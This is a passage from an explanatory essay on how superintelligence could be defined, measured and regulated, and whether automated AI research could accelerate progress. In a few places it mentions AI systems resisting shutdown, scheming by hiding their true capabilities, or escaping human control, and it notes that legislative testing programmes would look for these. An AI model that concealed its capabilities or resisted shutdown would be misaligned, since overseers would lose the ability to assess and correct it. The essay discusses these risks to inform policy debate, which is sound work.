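| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

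The score shows where a system falls short of people. GPT-5, for instance, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. But the score can't detect superintelligence, because each domain is capped at ten points. A system that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same ten points for mathematics as GPT-5. A machine vastly more able than a well-educated adult in every domain would score 100, the same as one that only matched that adult.

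Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, and they list superintelligence separately, using Bostrom's definition. A superintelligence also might not score 100 on their test. A machine that could not process sound would lose all ten points for auditory processing, however brilliant it was at science, strategy and persuasion. Whether it counted as superintelligent would depend on whether Bostrom's "virtually all" domains allows an exception for hearing.

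Adding up the marks can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed and nothing on storing memories still gets nine points from those two domains, and asks whether something that can't retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that an average lets great strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point. They say a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten marks.

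Multiplying the marks instead of adding them would penalise gaps, but very harshly. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of ten marks) is zero if any mark is zero, so GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 0, the same score as a system that could do nothing.

### A pass mark against experts

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, borrowed the idea for a scale that runs from fixed automation (AAI-0) to full AGI (AAI-4), with superintelligence above it as AAI-5. Unlike the ten-domain score, this scale compares machines with teams of experts and can also rate machines that outperform those teams.

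Testers sort the tasks into families and give the same tasks to the machine and to an expert team under the same conditions. Every result gets a quality score between 0 and 1. The machine's margin in a family is

m = (machine's average − experts' average) / standard error of the difference.

The standard error measures how much the measured gap would typically vary because of chance in which tasks were chosen. It equals the spread of the task-by-task differences (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The machine passes a family if its margin reaches a threshold the testers announce beforehand, such as 2. Coverage is the share of families it passes.

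Suppose a family has 25 tasks, the machine averages 0.83, the experts average 0.80, and the task-by-task differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the margin is 0.03/0.01 = 3 and the machine passes. If it passes seven of ten families, its coverage is 0.7.

Chojecki requires coverage of at least 0.95 for superintelligence, so this machine fails. With ten families, even nine passes would give only 0.9. His formal condition also demands a sufficient margin in every family, which means coverage must be 1. He notes this but keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder". In a test with 100 families, a pass mark of 0.95 would allow five failures, while the stricter condition would allow none.

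A coverage of 0.7 doesn't show whether the machine narrowly failed in the other three families or was useless at them. The figure also depends on how the testers sort the tasks. If they split each of the seven successful families in two and the machine passed both halves, its coverage would rise to 14/17, or about 0.82, without any change in its abilities.

The test also doesn't require the large margin that Bostrom's "greatly" suggests. In the example, the machine needs a lead of 0.02 to pass. If the family had 2,500 tasks with the same spread, the standard error would shrink to 0.001 and a lead of 0.002 would be enough. Passing a threshold of 2 therefore shows that the machine is very probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. To capture "greatly", testers would also have to choose a minimum lead.

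Coverage is only one of six conditions. The machine must also keep improving itself without slowing down in at least 80 per cent of families; coordinate well with other agents and judge probabilities accurately; run cheaply; adopt new tools on its own; and be far beyond AAI-4 overall. Some of these conditions have little to do with how intelligent the machine is. A machine that outperformed every expert team at everything would surely meet Bostrom's definition, but it would fail this test if it was expensive to run or had stopped improving.

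Chojecki also offers a proof that a "baby AGI" at AAI-3 will become superintelligent in finite time. The proof assumes that any margin still below the threshold grows at or above some minimum rate. For example, a margin that starts at 0.5 and gains at least 0.1 with each unit of resources will reach a threshold of 2 within 15 units. The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption, which is exactly what people dispute when they doubt that AGI would lead to superintelligence.

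Chojecki describes the kinds of task that a test based on the scale should include, but so far he has not released the tasks or scored any real system. Comparing systems with humans would also take a lot of expert time. One task he describes is to build and maintain a small software product for thirty days. He wants at least five tasks in each family, and five such projects would occupy an expert team for 150 days.

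### What AI systems had done by 2026

Without a completed test, the best evidence is what AI systems have achieved. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results. OpenAI's systems produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. They also wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let users gain unauthorized privileges. Another project used AI to translate Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

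The Bun project averaged more than 35,000 lines a day, which no programmer could write by hand, so AI is superhuman at some kinds of programming, at least in speed. AI also seems to have reached the grid's top narrow level in chess and in predicting the shapes of proteins, where Morris and colleagues judged that AlphaFold outperformed the world's best scientists.

Performance in mathematics is harder to measure, because a list of solved problems doesn't show what percentage of mathematicians an AI system outperforms. A proof that people have failed to find is a superhuman result on that problem, and the Navier–Stokes proof, if it holds up, may meet Google DeepMind's standard of outperforming a large field on a single problem. But suppose a system tried 10,000 open problems and solved 100. The list would leave out the 9,900 failures, and to compare the system with mathematicians, we would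 also need to know how many of the same 10,000 they could solve with similar effort.

None of these results meets a general threshold. If current models are not yet Competent AGI, as Genewein and colleagues say, they can't be at the top of the grid's general column either. Nobody has measured their coverage against expert teams on Chojecki's scale. With a score of 57, GPT-5 fell short of the ten-domain definition of AGI in 2025, though newer models may have filled some of its gaps.

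Gaps between a system's abilities matter for safety as well as for classification. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that could engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure, and note that some such systems could arrive before AGI. If a test requires superhuman ability in nearly every field, dangerous systems could therefore exist before any system passes it.

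### Saturated tests and changing conditions

A benchmark saturates when the best systems score close to the maximum. According to Genewein and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report found that many benchmarks have saturated. If one system answers 49 of 50 questions correctly and another answers all 50, their scores are almost the same, although one may be far more capable. Testers can write harder questions, but they usually need to know the answers, so most tests can't measure ability much beyond that of human experts.

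Competitive games avoid this problem because the machines can play each other. In the Elo rating system that chess uses, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should get about 91 per cent of the possible score in their games. The system still works when no human could beat either player, but it can't be applied to most work, which has no rules that decide who won.

A score also depends on how people run the test. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the ten-domain definition for not saying whether performing well when prompted is enough. GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, so a tester who measured reasoning in that mode and speed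 in a faster one could report a total that the model did not reach in any single mode.

Tools also make the comparison harder. Hendrycks and colleagues regard internet search as a workaround that can hide an AI system's unreliable memory. But for most users, a correct answer is just as useful if the system looked it up. Human experts use tools too, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the fair comparison depends on the task. They would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

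Developers can also raise a score by training a model on questions very similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend checking for this by rewording the questions or asking new ones of the same kind. The score should drop noticeably only if the model has memorised the answers instead of learning the subject.

### Answers that no human can check

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. It takes a while to find by hand the two primes that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 is right. Mathematical proofs can also be easy to check. Many of the manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to follow the whole argument. In fields like these,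 testers could recognise an ability far beyond their own.

A test can penalise a machine for being better than the experts who supplied the answers. Suppose experts write an answer key for 100 difficult medical questions and get ten of them wrong. A machine that answered every question correctly would score 90, while one that gave the same answers as the experts, including their mistakes, would score 100. Other experts might find the errors by looking into the disagreements, but only if they could understand why the machine was right.

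Morris and colleagues expect that a superintelligence might also do things no human can, such as communicate with animals. We could not check a machine's translation of whale song against a human translator's, but we could play a call back to the whales and see whether they did what the translation predicted. We could test a weather or election forecast by waiting for the outcome.

Waiting for results is less useful when a machine recommends a school reform whose effects will take thirty years to appear. Even then, we would see only the effects of the policy we chose and would have to estimate those of the alternatives. Experts could judge the machine's reasoning in the meantime, but they might rate it highly only because the machine was good at convincing them.

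## Superintelligence in bills, public statements and agreements

Campaigners and politicians have written superintelligence into petitions, bills and official documents, although no test can yet detect it. Under one proposed American law, anyone who built a system that met its definition of superintelligence could go to prison for 20 years.

One way to compare the wordings is to imagine an "office system" that beats experts at most desk work, such as drafting contracts, auditing accounts and planning advertising campaigns. It can't improve itself, because it can't change its own program and is bad at AI research.

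### A petition for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's first definition from 2014. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists expects the work to be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

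By June 2026 the Statement had 134,015 signatories, up from 32,214 when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The office system would probably not count as superintelligence under this definition, because "most desk work" is much less than "essentially all cognitive tasks" and the system might beat the experts only narrowly.

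The Statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be or how to measure public support. Legislators would have to settle both questions, but Mowshowitz thinks the aim is to make it widely known that people object, which doesn't require a particular policy. *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, in The Daily Beast, quotes one supporter who said the Statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is a weaker demand than the Statement's own, under which a company that proved its system safe would still need the public's agreement.

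### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It sets three conditions for "artificial superintelligence":

1. The AI can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
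3. It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

An AI must meet all three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does. The second condition is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, because a machine can satisfy it by matching people. The third is more demanding and makes danger part of the definition. A brilliant self-improving machine that everyone agreed posed no serious risk would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition but not under this bill.

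The office system fails the third condition, so it isn't a superintelligence unless somebody could easily give it the ability to improve itself. If connecting it to a second program that rewrites its code would be enough, a regulator might count that as "easily" and say that the system already qualifies.

The definition has few direct consequences in the bill. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, advise Congress on whether AI systems might become superintelligent, and propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalisation. Developers' legal duties depend on a separate category, the "advanced artificial intelligence system", which covers any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of such systems would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Those who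 refused, or released a system without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, the page *S. 2938* on the bill-tracking site Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going much further with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary of the bill gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by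 overthrowing the U.S. government.

The office system meets the first definition on almost any reading, so developing it would be a crime. Developing some existing chatbots might also be a crime, because they can already match an ordinary person at translating, summarising, programming and solving mathematical problems, which is arguably a broad range of tasks. They are less likely to qualify if "human" means the best expert in each field, but the summary does not specify which humans count. This gap is serious because the proposal would put people in prison and impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids.

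The second definition covers dangerous systems that tests of general ability can miss. Under it, a system that could bring down a government would be illegal even if it were useless at most other things.

### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, published by the Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, justifies the change by citing the abilities of the most advanced systems. But its definition covers far more than those systems, because it adopts the existing legal definition of AI in section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions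 influencing real or virtual environments".

The office system fits this definition, but an email program that has learned to filter spam arguably does too. Trump has said that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics, replied that the new term exaggerates what AI can do now, according to The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* Companies also use "superintelligence" loosely, as in Meta's "personal superintelligence" and Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", but they don't apply it to spam filters.

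The order changes no existing law and places no duties on private companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* But it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and assess whether it should replace the definition of AI. Only Congress could adopt the new definition. If Congress replaced the current definition with one like Bostrom's, laws that now apply to AI might no longer cover any existing system, because none would qualify.

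In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), the commission would probably need a formal rulemaking process, and companies could argue that the mandate violates their right to free speech.

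On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Its commitments cover companies that train and deploy "frontier models", roughly the most advanced ones, whether or not those models are superintelligent. The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and assistance with biological or chemical weapons, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor, and to give a committee of independent directors oversight of the process. The Accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*, doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

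The new name could make public debate harder to follow. Someone who knows the word only from government websites might think the 134,015 signatories want to prohibit all AI. A politician could truthfully say that the government promotes "Super Intelligence" while opposing the kind of machine that Bostrom described.

| Text | Does the office system count as superintelligence? | What would follow for its developer |
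|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Probably not | Nothing directly |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No, unless it is easy to make it self-improving | Testing and disclosure if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, on almost any reading | Prohibition, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Executive order | Yes, like nearly all other AI | Nothing |
| White House Accord | It makes no difference | Voluntary controls and audits, if the developer signed |

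### Too low or too late

Anyone who wants to regulate superintelligence has to decide how capable a system must be before the rules apply. A low threshold would cover products that millions of people already use, but with a high one, regulators may not know that a system has passed it until the system exists.

The second problem is worse for superintelligence than for most products, because a regulator can test most products safely, while a superintelligence might be dangerous during the test. Chojecki's proposed comparison with expert teams could also take months, and the company might be using the system internally during that time. The Sanders–Casar proposal would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which might be difficult if the system had the abilities in the second definition.

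Lawmakers could forbid actions that are likely to produce superintelligence, rather than wait for a finished system. Mowshowitz reads the Statement roughly this way, as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. Under this reading, a company could break the rule even if its attempt failed, just as a driver can break the law by driving dangerously without hitting anyone. But we know a lot about which kinds of driving cause crashes, and nobody has seen a training run produce a superintelligence. One expert might put a run's chance of doing so at 10 per cent and another at one in a million, and a court would have no past cases to help it choose.

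The harm from a badly set threshold depends on what the law does to systems above it. A threshold set too low would do serious harm in a ban but would be tolerable in a requirement to provide information. If both bills covered the same ten harmless models, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make their developers do some tests and paperwork, while the Sanders–Casar bill would make the models illegal.

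### Measuring something else

Lawmakers can regulate something easier to measure than superintelligence itself. Road law, for example, forbids dangerous driving, which a court has to judge afterwards, but it also sets speed limits, which drivers can check as they go. Some people drive dangerously below the limit or safely above it, but the limit is still useful because it is clear and roughly tracks the danger.

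The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses computing power in this way. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Together they do 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so they reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in five million seconds, or about 58 days. The company can work this out before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do. The developer of the office system could work out its legal position in the same way.

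This kind of limit goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and better methods then halve the requirement twice. A new model with the same abilities would take 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and fall below the limit. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill partly addresses this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution, which could take longer than the next improvement in training.

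The limit also counts only the operations used in training. A company could train a model just below the limit, then run a million copies of it or run it very fast. It might reach Bostrom's collective or speed forms of superintelligence this way without ever exceeding the limit.

Specific dangerous abilities are a closer guide to harm than superintelligence is. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and see whether an AI system breaks into it, or try to shut the system down and see whether it resists. Neither test requires finding the best human in every field or deciding how many fields there are. The agency in the Sanders–Casar proposal would monitor systems for both abilities, and the companies that signed the Accord have agreed to watch for hacking.

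Unlike computing power, these abilities can be measured only once a model has been at least partly trained. Testers might also miss an ability because they didn't think to look for it or because the system concealed it. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme would test for scheming, which they define to include hiding "true capabilities".

Such definitions can also set the threshold too low. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts any behaviour contrary to the instructions of a system's operators as a "loss-of-control scenario". Taken literally, this includes a chatbot answering in French after its operator told it to use English.

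A law could use computing power to determine which systems the government tests, and dangerous abilities to determine which ones companies may release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does only the first. A developer that took part in its testing programme and supplied the required information could release its system however badly the system did in the tests, although Congress might use the results to write stricter rules later.

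An international ban would depend even more on things that outsiders can measure, because rival governments would have to check on each other. Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*.

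## Why superintelligence might transform the world: the argument from automated research

The bans and treaties that campaigners propose make sense only if superintelligence would matter far more than most inventions. The main reason to think it would is that it could do scientific research much better than people can, including research on building better AI.

### Good's last invention

Good gave the argument in 1965. It starts from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and has five steps:

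1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one more intelligent than itself.
4. That machine can design a still better one, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

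Steps 1 and 2 and the proviso in step 5 are premises, and the rest is supposed to follow from them. Step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 nearly follows from the premises. If the first machine was the best that people could design, a far better designer should be able to improve on it, unless that machine was already about as good as a machine can be.

Step 4 follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly from one machine to the next, a premise that Good left out. Suppose the second machine is 50 per cent more capable than the first, the third 25 per cent more capable than the second, the fourth 12.5 per cent more capable than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 2.4 times as capable as the first. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,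 2026) argues that it may not, because improvements may get harder to find or research may run short of something that AI can't supply.

Only step 5 requires that people control the machines. An intelligence explosion could happen without that control, but the machines might not invent what people wanted.

Step 1 is stronger than the argument requires. A machine that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else could start the same process, now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

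### The feedback condition

The process speeds up or dies away depending on how much harder each improvement is than the last and how much more research the improved AI can do. Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of the total research done on AI. For simplicity, assume that AI does all the research and that an AI twice as capable does twice as much per month.

If r is 1.25, capability doubles each time total research grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/1.25</sup>, or about 1.74, so each doubling takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as capable, so each doubling takes only 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long as the last, or about 13 per cent less time.

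If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/0.8</sup>, or about 2.38, times as much research as the one before. Dividing by two gives 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19 per cent longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the pace of progress stays steady. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
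|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In every row, ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable, but they take a quarter as long in the bottom row as in the top one. If r stayed at 1.25 forever, the doubling times would add up to only 7.7 years, at which point capability would become infinite. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, though most writers use it for any rapid rise in capability caused by AI doing AI research. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, this kind of growth typically slows long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. So even if r starts above 1, we would need to know how many doublings happen before it falls below 1.

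### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train a model to the same level with half the computing power. (A model that costs half as much to train isn't twice as clever, so this is only a rough stand-in for capability.)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the figure at about 1, which is on the border. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the main research inputs (staff and computing power for experiments). Each doubling of the inputs therefore came with about one doubling of efficiency.

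The value of r is very uncertain. The estimates they list for yearly efficiency gains range from 1.5 times for small models to ten times for the whole process of developing a model. If research inputs tripled each year in every case, r would be between about 0.4 and 2.1.

Another problem is that staff and chips grew together. If each contributed half of the research input, doubling only the staff would count as half a doubling of that input, and an r of 1 would fall to 0.5. Roughly the same would apply to an AI company that suddenly had a million digital researchers but no more chips.

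Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more optimistic about r in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think evidence from several kinds of software shows that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance. But they give only a "roughly even chance" that AI research done by AI would keep accelerating.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, a century of technological progress in a decade is likely, even without an accelerating loop.

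Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The number of AI researchers that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and the models need about a tenth as much of it to do the same work. Suppose AI and people contribute equally to research on 1 January. If both trends hold, by the end of the year AI contributes 25 times as much as it did and people contribute 1.04 times as much, so total research effort is about 13 times as large.

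Progress would grow less than thirteenfold, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and the easiest discoveries are made first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model that includes both effects. In that model, a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, or slightly less than a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used for training stops growing and advances in AI never speed up AI research, but research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with people. Under the model, this produces more than three hundred years of progress.

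MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace with a thought experiment that compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology speeds up, but people still think, sleep and hold elections at the usual rate. This is why they consider such a decade dangerous as well as promising.

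The calculation depends most on the assumption that AI can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking, including choosing which questions to pursue. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely that AI would reach this point within two decades. If AI can do only the easier half of the thinking, then even a ten-million-fold increase in that half would soon be limited by the other half.

### What happens if AI only gets cheaper

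The cost of running AI systems could keep falling even if the best systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing and better software cuts the computing needed for a given task by a factor of about three. Together, these would cut costs by a factor of 4.5 a year, which they round down to four.

At that rate, an AI workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten, because 4<sup>10</sup> is a little over a million. A project that only a very large company can afford now would cost about as much as a laptop in ten years. But if costs only halved each year, or fell fourfold a year for five years and then stopped falling, the workload would still cost about $1 million after ten years.

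The projection covers only what AI can already do. More capable systems may need much more computing, and cheaper AI does not always reduce total spending. For example, if hackers can afford a thousand times as many attacks, the companies they attack may have to spend more on AI to defend themselves. But Genewein and colleagues expect that AI no better than today's could industrialise much mental work, roughly as machines industrialised manual work.

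### Work that AI can't speed up

The same reasoning that limits a fast mind waiting for its experiments limits automated research as a whole. If AI can't speed up a share b of the work and does the rest s times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

times as fast. Suppose b is 10 per cent. Doing the other 90 per cent ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 5.3, and doing it a hundred times as fast gives 9.2. Even if AI did that 90 per cent instantly, the job would go only ten times as fast.

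Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that its AI system, Claude, produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

The share of the work that AI cannot do need not stay at 10 per cent. If AI took over four-fifths of that remaining work, the share would fall to 2 per cent and the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to fiftyfold. Even a permanent 10 per cent bottleneck, though it would rule out endless acceleration, would allow a speedup of almost tenfold, or nearly a century of progress in a decade.

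MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the overall pace of progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't set it. Suppose half of all progress comes from fields that AI speeds up twentyfold and the other half from fields that it doesn't speed up at all. The average pace is then 10.5 times the old one. But if the two halves were equally long consecutive stages of one project, the project would go only 1.9 times as fast. Their reply therefore works for mathematics and medicine as separate subjects, but not for a new drug that needs both a clever design and a long trial. Even a century of progress in a decade might disappoint people if most of it was in one field, such as mathematics.

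### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the sustained acceleration required for an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim, which needs much stronger evidence than its proponents have given. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, bottlenecks and physical limits slow progress, and huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in what programs can do.

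History gives him some support. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

However, r already accounts for this rising difficulty. Suppose a field needs 16 times as many researchers as it did forty years ago to keep doubling its performance every two years. Its ideas have become harder to find, but performance has doubled twenty times while research effort has doubled four times, so r is about 5. If the field's products could do its research, progress would accelerate sharply.

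Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because r would have to stay above 1 through many doublings. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of about 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about nine and a half doublings in efficiency, and nobody knows whether the next nine will come as easily. Some improvements have obvious limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. AI might therefore find all the improvements of this kind quickly, causing a burst of progress before the pace drops again.

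### Experiments take time

AI research depends heavily on experiments, and some experiments take the same amount of time no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million digital researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. The one study that tried to measure whether they could make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder was inconclusive.

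More chips would help, but they need buildings and electricity. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even a successful experiment doesn't speed up research immediately, because developers first have to train and deploy a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the feedback loop, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of further progress. In the example with r at 1.25, the tenth doubling took 3.4 months. If training and deploying each new model took six months, the AI doing the research could not benefit from its own improvements that quickly.

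MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers with abundant intelligence could get more from each experiment through better planning, run many experiments at once, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. To allow for the remaining delays, they assume that a century of progress in a decade would take about ten times as much research effort as their model suggests. Even their conservative scenario provides far more effort than that. But the tenfold allowance is a guess, and extra thinking can't make up for every delay. For example, if regulators require five years of data from patients, more research effort won't shorten the wait.

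### Better at AI research, but not at everything

An AI system might become excellent at improving AI without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, because AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a program run faster.

In that case, the loop could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy, and the resulting system might fall well short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains". But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn new skills from very few examples, which could quickly make it good at other domains too.

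### Evidence from 2026

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the simple calculation of r doesn't describe today's companies. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more research gets done when the AI improves slightly. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. So for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, a 4.5-point gain has to roughly double the amount of research done, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

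The best available estimate is that productivity rises by about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9 per cent a point (1.09<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4). A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

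Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But an average doesn't show whether the effect of each point has risen recently. If productivity rose by 5 per cent for each of the first twelve points and 22 per cent for each of the last four, the total would still be about fourfold, and the process would already have crossed the threshold. They think the effect of each point has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

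Anthropic has also started publishing an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did large parts of the task under close direction or worked more independently, but none of the work reached AL5.

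Anthropic reported these figures itself, compiling them from internal records that included Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures.

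Claude could also do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If it did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic also reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if coding used to take half of their research time, writing code eight times as fast would make their research less than 1.8 times as fast overall.

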